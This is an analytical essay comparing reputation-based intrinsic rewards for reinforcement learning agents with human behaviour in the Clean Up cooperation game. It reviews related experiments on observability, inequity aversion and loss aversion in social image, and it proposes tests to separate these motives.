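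Ren and colleagues also trained agents that could see reputations but whose payoffs did not depend on them ($w = 1$), to test whether rescaling was necessary. The table shows the share of agents that cooperated after training.

| Game | No reputation | Information only | LR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, mild ($T = 1.1$, $S = -0.1$) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, strong ($T = 1.3$, $S = -0.3$) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
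| Snowdrift, another name for Chicken ($T = 1.3$, $S = 0.3$) | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stag hunt, where cooperating is best if the other does too ($T = 0.7$, $S = -0.3$) | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Information was enough in every game except the strong prisoner's dilemma. There, the agents needed reputation to affect their reward directly.

The sizes of the ratings help to explain why. Even at a temptation of 1.37, cooperators had an average reputation of around 0.75, while defectors stayed below 0.1. If those reputations held for every weight, an agent facing a cooperator would receive roughly the following rewards:

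| Weight $w$ | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting | Cooperation in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 92% |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0% |

Cooperation was common when the ratings made it clearly better than defection and disappeared when they did not. An agent facing a defector is still better off defecting, because cooperating brings a loss. LR2 thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, just as the reputation reward does with the public goods game.

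This kind of cooperation is fragile. At a temptation of 1.30, 82 percent of agents cooperated when all of them used LR2. When 10 percent of the agents pursued only payoff, cooperation fell to 35 percent, and when 30 percent did, it fell to zero. Cooperation also almost disappeared when each agent had eight neighbours instead of four. These tests seem to use a weight of 0.6, since their baseline figures match those for that setting.

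### Does a good reputation make exploitation worse?

Song and colleagues object that LR2 punishes the wrong agents. Suppose an agent pays 0.1 to help a partner who gives nothing in return. With ratings from −1 to 1 and a weight of 0.5, its reward is:

| Reputation | Share of the payoff that counts | Reward when exploited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | −0.10 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.05 |
| −1 | 0% | 0 |

The better an agent's reputation, the more it loses by being exploited. Song and colleagues call this an amplified punishment, but the loss never exceeds the 0.1 set by the game itself. LR2 reduces the loss for agents with lower reputations, most of all for those with the worst.

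Good reputations also increase gains. If both agents help, each earns 0.4 with a reputation of 1 but only 0.2 with a reputation of 0. An agent that expects cooperation benefits from a good reputation, while one that expects to be exploited is better off with a bad one. Early in learning, when most agents still defect, the incentive could easily favor a bad reputation.

On the grid that Ren and colleagues used, few cooperators would gain from a worse reputation for long, because only those surrounded entirely by defectors have a negative payoff. With $S$ at −0.33, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour and three defecting ones still earns $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$. Cooperators also form clusters as training goes on, and a good reputation benefits those inside a cluster.

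The objection does not apply directly to the reputation reward, because that reward is an added term, not a multiplier. An agent fined 50 loses 50 however much it contributes. But the getting-ahead penalty has a similar effect by design, since it is largest for the most exploited cleaner. The difference is that an agent can't do better by having a bad reputation instead, because the penalty for falling behind is much larger.

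Adding a reputation term to the reward also suits Clean Up better than multiplying the reward by reputation, as LR2 does. An agent earns nothing while it is cleaning, so under LR2's formula its better reputation would not affect its reward until it returned to the orchard and ate. With an additive term, the reward changes as soon as the agent's reputation improves.

### A new goal or an aid to learning?

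Hughes and colleagues see the reputation reward mainly as a nudge towards cleaning. They call intrinsic motivation mathematically equivalent to shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards to guide its learning. Extra rewards can help an agent find the behaviour that was already best, or they can change which behaviour is best.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which added rewards are certain to leave the best policies unchanged. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$ of the world. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra

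$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero at the end, the total extra reward depends only on where the agent started. Every policy receives the same extra amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that adding any other kind of reward may make a worse policy look best, unless one knows more about the problem.

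The reputation reward is not potential-based, because it penalises a reputation deficit on every step that the deficit lasts. Suppose an agent's reputation falls 3 below the average, stays there for 50 steps and then catches up. With a falling-behind penalty of 2.7 per unit, the agent loses 8.1 on each step, or 405 in all. If the same penalty were used as a potential, the agent would lose about 8 when it fell behind, receive a small amount on each step while it stayed there and get 8.1 back when it caught up. After discounting, these would add up to zero.

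The theorem is about a single learner, but the same reasoning applies to groups. If the other agents' policies are held fixed, adding a potential-based reward does not change an agent's best reply. The group therefore has the same equilibria with or without the added reward, although the reward may affect which one it reaches.

A reward that doesn't fit the formula may still leave the best policy in a particular game unchanged. In the linear public goods game, however, the reputation reward can change it, because a large enough penalty for falling behind makes matching the others better than giving nothing. The reward also changes the best policy at the end of an episode of Clean Up, when cleaning can no longer produce any apples but still reduces the penalty. The reward therefore gives agents a new goal. It may also help them learn, and Hughes and colleagues may be right that this is its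 main effect in practice.

An experiment could separate the two effects by switching the reward off after training and letting the agents continue to learn. They would keep taking turns at the river if the reward had only helped them discover cleaning, but would gradually return to free riding if it had been sustaining their cooperation. Some cleaning might survive in either case, because a lone cleaner earns more than a member of a group in which nobody cleans.

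### How a costly motive could evolve

In the Zurich experiment, students who built their reputations strategically and ignored the recipient's score earned 1.23 times the average in their session. Those who rewarded generous recipients and behaved the same, or nearly the same, whether scores were public or private earned 0.69 times the average. Engelmann and Fischbacher conclude that, in an evolutionary version of their game, the strategic players would drive out the others. A motive to contribute for its own sake would therefore need something to protect it from being driven out.

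*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes et al., 2019) simulated the evolution of intrinsic rewards among 50 agents that played the games Clean Up and Harvest. Each agent learned to play by reinforcement learning, with an intrinsic reward that a small neural network calculated from what everyone in its group had recently earned. Network weights that did well spread through the population with small random changes, so the simulation selected motives while individual agents learned behaviour.

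| Who played together | How selection worked | Result in Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | Each agent's motive succeeded or failed with its own earnings | No better than having no social motive |
| Agents that had cleaned similar amounts | Each agent's motive succeeded or failed with its own earnings | High group earnings |
| Random groups whose members shared one motive | The motive succeeded or failed with the group's total earnings | High group earnings |

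Agents needed both a social motive and grouping with similar agents to do well. When similar agents were grouped without a social motive, they earned no more than the baseline, which was close to zero in Clean Up.

The result for matched groups fits the idea of competitive altruism, that generosity can benefit the giver by attracting better partners. But the experimenters matched the agents themselves, using an accurate count of each agent's cleaning in the previous episode. They did not test whether agents would choose partners this way, or whether free riders could fake the signal. The evolved motives also depended on others' rewards rather than their contributions. In Clean Up, the successful network seemed mainly to make other agents' rewards rewarding, which is closer to altruism than to a concern for reputation. The simulation therefore supports the claim that, under the right conditions,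 a social motive can evolve even when acting on it puts an agent at a disadvantage, but it does not show that an aversion to a lower reputation would evolve.

### Who decides what counts as contributing?

In the DeepMind model, the designers decided that cleaning earns a good reputation, while in LR2 and COOPER the agents decide this themselves. However, when Ren and colleagues replaced LR2's learned ratings with fixed rules, some of the rules did about as well. The table shows the share of agents that cooperated at four levels of temptation.

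| How agents earn a good reputation | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours learn how to rate them (LR2) | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| By cooperating (image scoring) | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| By cooperating, or by refusing to help someone with a bad reputation (simple standing) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| By helping the good and refusing to help the bad (stern judging) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

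Ren and colleagues conclude that learned ratings generally produce more cooperation, particularly in stronger dilemmas. But in their figures, simple standing produced more cooperation than learned ratings at the two highest temptations. Image scoring, the closest of these rules to the contribution level in Clean Up, was never more than five percentage points behind LR2. The main advantage of learned ratings is that designers do not need to know a good rule in advance, since a poorly chosen rule can fail badly, as stern judging did.

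Agents can also learn a standard from what others punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), every agent can see all the punishments in the group. Each agent learns to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and has a built-in motive to punish in line with the group. Shared norms emerged in these populations. The agents learn what the norm is, but the approach still relies on an intrinsic reward for enforcing it.

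Hughes and colleagues suggest a mechanism like this for future versions of their model, but they warn that agents that follow the crowd can settle on arbitrary norms, citing a 2022 paper by Köster and colleagues on silly and harmful rules. For example, if a group began to punish anyone who left the orchard, agents would take each punishment as further evidence that leaving was wrong, and the river would fill with waste.

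Combining learned norms with the reputation reward could make this worse. An agent that dislikes falling behind will try to keep up on whatever the group counts as a contribution, whether or not it helps anyone. Hughes and colleagues propose selection between groups as a remedy, so that groups with wasteful norms die out and those that reward cleaning spread. This would require many groups with different norms, and enough time for differences in their harvests to affect which groups survive, so it could not correct a single group that had settled on a bad norm.

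## The Clean Up experiment with people and with agents

If the reputation reward describes a real human motive, people and agents should react similarly when it becomes harder to see who is contributing. Hughes and colleagues tested this with 120 students from University College London, who played Clean Up in 24 groups of five. Every group played seven episodes in an identifiable condition and seven in an anonymous one. Half the groups started with each condition, so that practice or boredom would not favour either.

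In the identifiable condition, each player's character had its own colour, and five coloured bars showed how much each player had cleaned recently. In the anonymous condition, the other four characters were all lavender, and players saw only their own bar. Players could still watch nearby characters clean, but some of the map was off their screen in 94 percent of steps.

Before playing, the students completed six tutorials, which called the pollution "dirt" to avoid prompting environmental concerns. They received £15 plus half a penny per point, and earned about £31 on average. They did not know exactly how long an episode would last, which made it harder to stop cleaning just before the end.

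The researchers trained a separate population of 120 agents for each condition, so each agent experienced only one condition, whereas each student played under both. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, or 100,000 episodes, and played every episode with four others from its population. The agents then stopped learning, and the researchers divided each population into 24 groups and ran seven episodes per group. In the anonymous condition, substantial noise corrupted the contribution levels that agents received.

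### People and agents side by side

| Average per episode | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of cleaning (whole group) | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Points earned (whole group) | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Turn taking (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality (higher means less overlap) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

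The totals for people and agents are not directly comparable, because human episodes had twice as many steps and apples regrew at different rates. But the differences between conditions were in the same direction for both groups on all four measures, and much larger for the agents. When identifiable, agents cleaned 41 percent more and earned 78 percent more, while people cleaned 18 percent more and earned 25 percent more.

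All these differences are statistically significant, but with 336 episodes of human play even small differences can be significant. Hughes and colleagues write that "anonymity destroys cooperation" among both people and agents, which is too strong for the human data. Anonymous students still cleaned 85 percent as much as identifiable ones (about 67 steps per player in a two-minute episode, compared with 79).

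Groups of five free riders collected about 548 apples, and groups of five cleaners collected about 1,861. The students' scores fit one point per apple, since at two apples per point the average student would have collected more than players in the all-cleaner groups did. Ignoring fines, identifiable groups therefore got about 52 percent of the way from the free riders' total to the cleaners' total, and anonymous groups got 33 percent of the way. Anonymity reduced cooperation but did not eliminate it, and even the identifiable groups were far from full cooperation.

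The students' returns changed little with practice. The difference between a group's first and last episodes was not statistically significant in either condition, regardless of which condition came first. Each comparison involved only 12 groups, so it could have missed a moderate improvement. Still, people behaved this way within minutes, while the agents had 100,000 episodes of training. The human data are therefore useful for testing how trained agents behave, but they offer little evidence on whether the reward works mainly by influencing learning, as Hughes and colleagues believe.

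### Concern about being watched

After the experiment, the students rated on a seven-point scale how much they had worried about what others thought of their cleaning. The average was 4.03 in the identifiable condition and 1.82 in the anonymous one. Ninety-four percent said they had paid attention to the display with five bars, but only 33 percent said the same of the display with just their own bar.

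These answers are the most direct evidence that the identifiable condition made people think about their reputations. They also suggest that people cared about their own bar mainly in relation to the others. However, the students answered after playing both conditions, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected, and an average of 4 is only the middle of the scale. A stronger test would be whether the students who worried most changed their cleaning most between conditions.

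We also can't tell from the question why they worried. Players could fine one another in both conditions, but free riders were easier to identify when everyone had a different colour and a visible bar. Some students may have cleaned only to avoid fines, not because they disliked a low reputation in itself.

### How the researchers scored turn taking

To measure turn taking, the researchers listed the order in which players entered the river to clean. In effect, an entry scores 0 if the same player also made the previous entry, 0.25 if one other entry came in between, 0.5 for two, 0.75 for three and 1 for four or more. The group's score is the average over all entries. It is 0 if one player does all the cleaning and 1 if all five take turns in a fixed order.

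The papers do not compare these scores with chance, but the calculation is short. If each entry is equally likely to come from any of the five players, the expected score in a long sequence is

$$\frac{0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + 0.8^4}{4} \approx 0.59$$

The students' scores of 0.62 and 0.58 fall on either side of this figure. If players never enter twice in a row but the order is otherwise random, the expected score rises to 0.68, above the students' score in either condition. Only the identifiable agents, at 0.75, were clearly more orderly than chance. The claim that human groups solved Clean Up by taking turns is therefore overstated, although they took turns slightly more when identifiable.

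The score also depends on how many players clean. Two players who alternate perfectly score 0.25, and three who rotate perfectly score 0.5. If players enter in random order, the expected score is 0.51 for four players and 0.59 for five. The students' score could therefore have risen by 0.04 because more people went to the river, even if they didn't take turns.

A second measure of timing divides each episode into ten periods and scores how evenly the group spread its cleaning across them, with 1 for a perfectly even spread. Groups of students scored 0.85 when identifiable and 0.84 when anonymous, and groups of agents scored 0.87 and 0.84, respectively. Groups that cleaned more evenly earned more, but the difference between conditions was very small.

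#### Territories

A group could also share the work by dividing up the river. To measure this, the researchers counted how many different players visited each spot in the river. If all five players enter the river, their formula reduces to

$$\text{territoriality} = \frac{1}{\text{average number of players who visited each spot}}$$

The score is 1 if no two players ever use the same spot. The papers give 0 as the score for identical territories, but five players who all visit the same spots would score 0.2. The students' average scores correspond to roughly 2.8 visitors per spot when they were identifiable and 2.4 when they were anonymous. The agents' scores correspond to about 2.4 and 1.7.

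Players who spend longer in the river tend to cover more of it, so their paths overlap more. A group with only one cleaner automatically scores 1 for territoriality. Lower territoriality may therefore be a side effect of more cleaning, so the four measures in the table are not four independent points of agreement between people and agents.

#### Why turns and not territories?

Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn taking is easier to learn than keeping to separate territories. A cleaner coming back from the river is a reliable cue that apples will soon become scarce unless somebody else goes, and a player in the orchard can learn to respond to it. Territories are harder to discover by chance, because an agent that moves at random is unlikely to stay in one small area, and five agents are even less likely to stay in five separate ones. People do not start by moving at random, but experience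 with video games may lead them to explore the whole map.

The researchers connect this to the game theorist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, a solution that people settle on because it stands out. They propose that for learning agents, the solution that stands out is the one easiest to learn.

This explanation would apply to agents with many different motives, so turn taking is weaker evidence for the reputation reward in particular. But turn taking was not inevitable, because agents in earlier studies of Clean Up developed different spatial and temporal strategies depending on their intrinsic rewards. The reward's short memory also favours turn taking, because an agent that leaves the river soon falls behind whoever cleans next and so has a reason to go back.

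### Does turn taking explain the higher returns?

Groups that took turns more also earned more. The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the benefit of identifiability came through turn taking. This method first estimates how much identifiability increases turn taking, then how much returns rise with turn taking once condition is taken into account. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, in points per group:

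| Effect of identifiability on group return | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 244.9 | 264.8 |
| Through turn taking | 70.9 | 123.6 |
| Remainder | 174.0 | 141.2 |
| Share through turn taking | 29% | 47% |

The researchers controlled which condition each group played in, but not how much its members took turns. A group whose members were all willing to help would probably have sent more players to the river and also harvested more, even if the order of entry made no difference.

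The amount of cleaning may account for most of the benefit of being identifiable. Identifiable players cleaned for 11.8 more steps on average. In the human data, each extra step of average cleaning went with 3.69 more apples per player, so 11.8 steps would predict about 218 more apples for a group of five. The actual difference in return was 245 points. This prediction also rests on a correlation and overlaps with the estimate for turn taking, but it leaves little of the difference for turn taking to explain separately.

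### One experiment, two interpretations

The 2021 and 2025 papers present the same data but draw different conclusions. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) first titled the 2021 paper *Deep reinforcement learning models the emergent dynamics of human cooperation*, then later revised and retitled it. In the original version, they took it as established that people contribute more when others can identify them. Their "crucial test" was whether the model could predict where and when people clean, because earlier experiments on reputation used abstract games without space or time. They concluded that the motive for a good reputation leads groups to take turns.

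In 2025, Hughes and colleagues put more emphasis on anonymity. They identified two facts that any model of behaviour in Clean Up should reproduce: people cooperate when they can identify each other and track contributions, and contribute little when they are anonymous. Their model is the first to reproduce both. They also named competitive altruism as the theory behind the reward.

The later paper is more cautious about what this proves. Hughes and colleagues accept that other mechanisms could produce the same two facts, and they do not claim that reputation is necessarily what makes people cooperate in the game. They also dropped the earlier version's assumption that the brain encodes reputation as an intrinsic reward. But in the caption to the main figure of human results, they still attribute the change in behaviour to an intrinsic motivation for reputation, although the experiment only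 changed what players could see.

The more cautious interpretation is easier to defend, but the two facts are a weaker test than they seem. Many experiments had already found that people give more when others can identify them, and the researchers designed the anonymous condition to weaken the agents' reputation reward. It was harder to predict where and when the agents would clean, so McKee and colleagues chose the more demanding test, but the human result on it was small.

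### What anonymity does to the agents

An agent given the group's average contribution level would receive the same reputation reward even if all the other agents looked alike. Anonymity matters in the model because the researchers also corrupted the scores each agent uses to calculate its reward.

A simple calculation illustrates the effect. With accurate scores and average weights, an agent that is behind gains 2.7 for each unit by which it narrows the gap. Suppose the noise is so strong that the agent appears to be behind half the time and ahead half the time, whatever it does. On average, raising its contribution level by one unit relative to the group is then worth

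$$0.5 \times 2.7 - 0.5 \times 0.18 = 1.26$$

This is less than half the original incentive, and it is the same for an agent that is actually ahead, which would lose 0.18 per unit if the scores were accurate. Anonymous agents therefore still have an incentive to clean, but that incentive no longer depends on whether they have done their share. That could explain why they cleaned less but still cleaned a fair amount, and why their order of entry was close to random.

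McKee and colleagues instead say that agents in the anonymous condition did not receive updates about the contributions of players more than nine squares away. The two papers report identical results, so they appear to be describing the same agents. Both accounts may be partly right, since Hughes and colleagues also mention that agents receive contribution levels only for players in view. The difference matters because an agent in the orchard that gets no updates about distant cleaners may underestimate the group average and receive little penalty for staying where it is.

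#### Information without a social motive

Corrupting the scores also takes away information that agents could use to decide when to clean, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a weaker reputation reward from the effect of poorer information. The researchers could separate them by training some agents with an accurate reward but noisy observations, and others with accurate observations but a noisy reward. They could also give accurate scores to agents that have no social motive.

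The human experiment has the same problem. Even a selfish player should clean if no one else is going to, and the five bars show whether anyone is cleaning, even when the river is off the screen. The display might have helped selfish students avoid the worst outcome and take over from one another at the river. It could also have had the opposite effect, by showing them when it was safe to free ride. The questionnaire suggests that students thought about others' opinions, but better coordination could still explain part of the difference.

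The researchers changed the colours and the bars together, so they also cannot tell which mattered. Players could use distinct colours alone to recognise a free rider they had seen in the orchard, whereas bars without distinct colours would show how much others were cleaning but not who was cleaning.

### Could inequity aversion explain the result?

Hughes and colleagues argue that rival models do not predict an effect of anonymity. Agents with inequity aversion or a social value orientation respond to how rewards are distributed, regardless of who receives them. Agents that imitate how "nice" their peers are need to know how much cleaning others do, but not who does it. The researchers make similar arguments about agents that seek social influence and agents that can sign contracts.

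This argument is based on how the models work, but the comparison between them is uneven. The reputation reward does not need identities either, and it predicts an effect of anonymity only because the researchers degraded the information it uses. If they also degraded the information that inequity-averse agents have about others' rewards, those agents would probably cooperate less too. An agent that imitates niceness would have less to imitate if it could not tell how much others were cleaning. A fair comparison would train each kind of agent with accurate information and then with equally poor information.

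For people, the argument depends on whether they can tell who is earning more. Each step of cleaning below the group average was associated with 0.97 more apples than the average, so a student who noticed that her bar was usually the lowest could reasonably infer that she was earning more. If that made her feel guilty, she could clean more. In the anonymous condition, she would have had less reason to notice.

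The slope of −0.97 measures how much the average player gained by cleaning less. Earnings also depended on skill and luck, so the slope doesn't show how reliably cleaning predicts any one player's earnings. The bars showing contributions faded quickly when a player stopped cleaning, and students would have had to remember them over a whole episode to estimate earnings well. Concern about reputation requires less memory and inference, since the bars show contributions directly, and it also fits the questionnaire better. The data therefore favour some concern about how one's contributions look to others, but not strongly enough to rule out inequity aversion.

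#### Contributions or payoffs on the screen

An economic experiment helps show whether people translate contributions into earnings. In *Contribution and Payoff Feedback in Public Good Experiments with Punishment*, Nikiforakis divided 48 students into groups of four for ten rounds of the linear public goods game. After each round, half the groups saw what each member had contributed and the other half saw what each member had earned. Participants could calculate either one from the other. They could then pay 1 unit to reduce another member's earnings by 2.

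Groups that saw contributions kept giving about half their endowments, while groups that saw earnings gave steadily less after the second round. With six groups of each kind, the difference after the fifth round was significant only at the 10 percent level. But Nikiforakis (2010), in *Feedback, punishment and cooperation in public good experiments*, also found significantly less cooperation when people saw earnings.

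Someone who cared only about payoffs and understood the game should have behaved the same way with either display, so the result suggests that people respond to the comparison they are shown and do not fully work out the other one. This makes it less likely that students in Clean Up looked at bars showing cleaning and felt guilty about their apples.

However, these experiments do not show that reputation was the reason. In the version with 48 students, Nikiforakis gave group members new identifying numbers in every round so that nobody could build an individual reputation. He suggests that the display influences the standard of contribution a group settles on. People who saw contributions were also somewhat more likely to punish, which may have helped sustain giving. The reputation reward could still explain the results, because it needs only a comparison with the current average, but so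 could a wish to follow a visible norm.

### An experiment that could separate the motives

A new version of Clean Up could remove the fining tool and vary the display and the players' starting points separately. The predictions for the reputation reward apply its formula exactly as written. The next column gives predictions for people who want others to see them as generous, a motive closer to competitive altruism.

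| Change to the identifiable condition | Reputation reward | Wish to be seen as generous | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players see the group's average cleaning, but not who did it | No change | Less cleaning | No change, if players infer earnings from cleaning |
| A player sees everyone's bar, but knows that nobody sees hers | No change | She cleans less | No change |
| Some players start with extra points, which everyone can see | No change | No change | Players with extra points clean more than the rest |

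The extra points are the best test of inequity aversion. They create a difference in earnings that has nothing to do with cleaning, and because they do not change the value of an apple, they give selfish players no reason to behave differently. The experimenter would have to choose the recipients at random and tell everyone so, or players might take a high score as a sign of free riding. A large bonus would also help, since the average student earned about 220 points per episode and might ignore a difference of 10. Some players might think that recipients owed the group more, which would mix reputation with fairness again. Combining the bonus with hidden bars would show whether recipients cleaned more even when nobody could see them.

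Hiding one player's bar from the others would test whether people clean to keep up with a private standard or because others are watching. If students cleaned just as much when their own bars were hidden, the formula would still describe their behaviour well, but competitive altruism would not. To make the test convincing, the experimenter would also have to stop others from recognising the player at the river.

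### Inferring motives from behaviour

Researchers could also work backwards from recordings of play to the rewards that would best explain it, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, examined when this can separate what agents want for themselves from how much they care about others. In their model, agent $i$ maximises

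$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\theta_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own reward, and $\theta_i$ is its level of altruism. An agent with $\theta_i = 0$ is selfish, one with $\theta_i = 1$ weighs the others' average reward equally with its own, and one with $\theta_i < 0$ prefers others to do badly.

Observing a single group leaves its members' rewards ambiguous. A cook who keeps passing ingredients to a colleague may enjoy passing them or may want the colleague to finish the dish. If the cook works with someone with different tastes, the two explanations predict different behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that an observer can identify each agent's altruism exactly, and the agent's own rewards up to a constant, from two groups whose other members behave differently enough. The proof assumes that the agents are in a particular kind of equilibrium and that the observer knows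 their policies.

They also tested the idea on simulated agents with limited data. In randomly generated three-player games, their best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 when it used data from four different groups, and 0.352 when it used the same amount of data from only one group, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. In a kitchen game with three chefs who worked in pairs, the error was 0.008 with data from all three pairs and 0.076 with data from one.

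The existing Clean Up recordings do not suit this method well, because each student stayed in the same group for all 14 episodes. The method would also need new terms for reputation and inequity aversion, since a single altruism weight cannot represent a dislike of falling behind. The method assumes that players know one another's preferences and are equally altruistic towards everyone, which is doubtful for students in an anonymous game. Clean Up is much larger than the games in these tests. The kitchen had 3,420 possible states, whereas 20 river squares, each clean or dirty, have more than a million combinations.

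A simpler analysis of the existing recordings could still be useful, because the reputation reward makes a prediction about individuals, but the main comparisons between people and agents use group averages. Researchers could check whether students tended to go to the river after their own bars fell below the group average, and whether they did so less often when they could not see the other bars. The analysis would have to account for how dirty the river was and whether anyone else was already cleaning, because both could also affect a selfish player's decision.

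As long as players who clean less also tend to eat more, neither approach would easily distinguish guilt about earnings from concern about reputation. Moving students between groups would change their companions but largely preserve this link between cleaning and eating. If some students also received extra points at random, the recordings would include players who were ahead in earnings but not behind in cleaning.

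## Is falling behind worse than getting ahead is good?

The Clean Up experiment compared players who could see one another's contributions with players who could not. This comparison cannot show whether players disliked being below the group average more than they liked being above it, although the reputation reward assumes that they did. Other experiments bear on this, but they test three claims that are easy to confuse:

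- People give more when others observe them.
- A reputation loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.
- A reputation deficit hurts more than an equal lead pleases.

The reputation reward depends on the claim about deficits. A reputation loss is a drop below one's own earlier level, while a deficit is a level below one's peers', and either can occur without the other. Suppose the group average stays at 4. A player whose contribution level falls from 10 to 6 loses reputation, but her penalty under the DeepMind formula shrinks from 1.08 to 0.36 because she is now closer to the average. A player who climbs from 1 to 3 gains reputation, but she still has a deficit and is now penalized 2.7 on every step.

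The formula also goes further than the claim about deficits, because its getting-ahead penalty makes a lead unpleasant. The claim would hold even if people enjoyed a lead a little. An experiment that finds a strong fear of coming last therefore supports the falling-behind penalty but not the getting-ahead penalty.

### Giving in front of others

People give more when others can see them, but the average effect is small. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018) combined 134 estimates from 117 papers, covering 788,164 people, in *Does observability affect prosociality?* The average correlation between being observed and being generous was 0.141. If the observed and unobserved groups are the same size and giving follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen observed person gives more than a randomly chosen unobserved one about 58 percent of the time, versus 50 percent if observation had no effect.

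The effect also varies a lot between settings. Bradley and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 0.18, which is larger than the average effect itself. If the effects follow a bell curve too, observation would make people less generous in about one setting in five. Several features of a study went with stronger effects:

| Stronger effect | Correlation | Weaker effect | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
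| Social dilemmas | 0.25 | Bargaining games | 0.12 |
| Repeated decisions | 0.27 | A single decision | 0.11 |
| Others can respond to the decision later | 0.25 | The decision has no such consequences | 0.12 |
| Laboratory | 0.17 | Outside the laboratory | 0.08 |

Clean Up has all the features on the left, so its players should react to visibility more than most. But when Bradley and colleagues analysed the features together, only repetition still had a significant effect.

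The correlation was 0.35 for outsiders who only watched but 0.15 for fellow players, which theories of reputation did not predict. If people give in order to get something back, fellow players should be the most effective audience, because they can repay generosity within the experiment. Bradley and colleagues suggest that the outsiders watched more intently, and in one of the studies they stood directly behind the participants.

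An audience does not always have an effect, even when it is real and giving requires a sacrifice. In *Green when seen?* (Lange, Brick and Dewitte, 2020), participants repeatedly chose between finishing a laboratory session sooner and wasting less energy on a bank of lights. Being observed did not make them noticeably more willing to save energy.

#### Shame without loss aversion

More giving in public could come from a fear of shame, a wish for honour, or both. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modelled how an audience affects giving. If nobody gets paid for giving, a simple version of their model has each person choose a contribution $a$ to maximise

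$$v a - C(a) + x\gamma\, E[v \mid a]$$

Here $v$ is how much the person values contributing for its own sake, $C(a)$ is the cost, $x$ is how visible the contribution is, and $\gamma$ is how much the person wants to seem generous. The last term, $E[v \mid a]$, is the audience's best guess about $v$ after seeing the contribution. People give more when their contributions are more visible because a larger gift improves the audience's opinion of them. The full model also includes payment for giving, which can make a gift less impressive because the giver may have wanted the money.

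In this model, an extra unit of good opinion is worth the same to a person whether others think well or badly of them, so there is no loss aversion. Shame can still be a stronger motive than honour, depending on how many people give. Suppose people can only give or refuse, and a share $p$ of them give. If the audience's guesses are right on average, then

$$p \times \text{honour from giving} = (1-p) \times \text{shame from refusing}$$

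where honour and shame are how far the audience's opinion moves above or below its opinion of the average person. If 90 percent of people give, refusing lowers the audience's opinion nine times as much as giving raises it. If only 10 percent give, honour is nine times as large as shame. People may therefore work harder to avoid shame simply because generosity is common. To test for an aversion to falling behind, an experimenter has to make exposure equally informative at the top and the bottom.

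### Falling below one's own earlier rank

Petrishcheva, Riener and Schildberg-Hörisch (2022), in *Loss aversion in social image concerns*, tested whether people will do more to repair a reputation that has just fallen than to improve one that has just risen. In their experiment in Düsseldorf, 345 participants took two quizzes from a standard intelligence test, one easier than the other, in random order. Another 38 participants served as observers. The quiz takers received no money for correct answers.

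After the first quiz, each participant learned what percentage of an earlier group of students had done better, and showed this rank to two observers. The second rank covered both quizzes, so it was based on the same 48 questions for everyone. Participants who took the easy quiz first usually saw their rank get worse, while those who took the hard one first usually saw it improve. By varying the order, the researchers changed what people compared their second rank with but not how well they did overall.

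Participants then had a chance to lie. Each privately rolled a die twice and reported the numbers. The computer added the first number to the score of everyone in the comparison group and the second to the participant's own score. Nobody could check the rolls, and the observers, who would see the final rank, did not know that dice had affected it. Honest participants would report about the same average for both rolls, but the reported averages were 3.43 for the comparison group and 4.03 for themselves.

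Participants who said they cared about others' opinions lied more after their rank fell than after it rose, but the evidence was fairly weak ($p = 0.075$). The whole sample showed no significant difference ($p = 0.40$). The contrast was clearer among people whose rank had changed by no more than 10 percentage points. In that group, people whose rank had fallen lied significantly more, and this was also true when the comparison included only those who cared about their image. Among those who cared, the estimated gap between the two reported rolls was about two points larger for people just below their previous rank than for people just above it.

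Petrishcheva and colleagues looked for this jump because a fall in rank can hurt more than an equal rise pleases even without loss aversion. This happens if each improvement in rank matters a little less than the one before, but lying would then change gradually. With loss aversion, improvements suddenly become less valuable at the earlier rank, so the researchers expected lying to change suddenly there.

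But a kink does not fully explain the jump. Someone whose rank has slipped by one percentage point can undo the loss with a very small lie. Any further lie then has the same value for her as for someone whose rank never fell. If both are thinking about their final ranks, they should lie by about the same amount, and a difference should appear only after larger falls. The jump makes more sense if people react to learning that their rank has fallen, even when they could easily reverse the fall.

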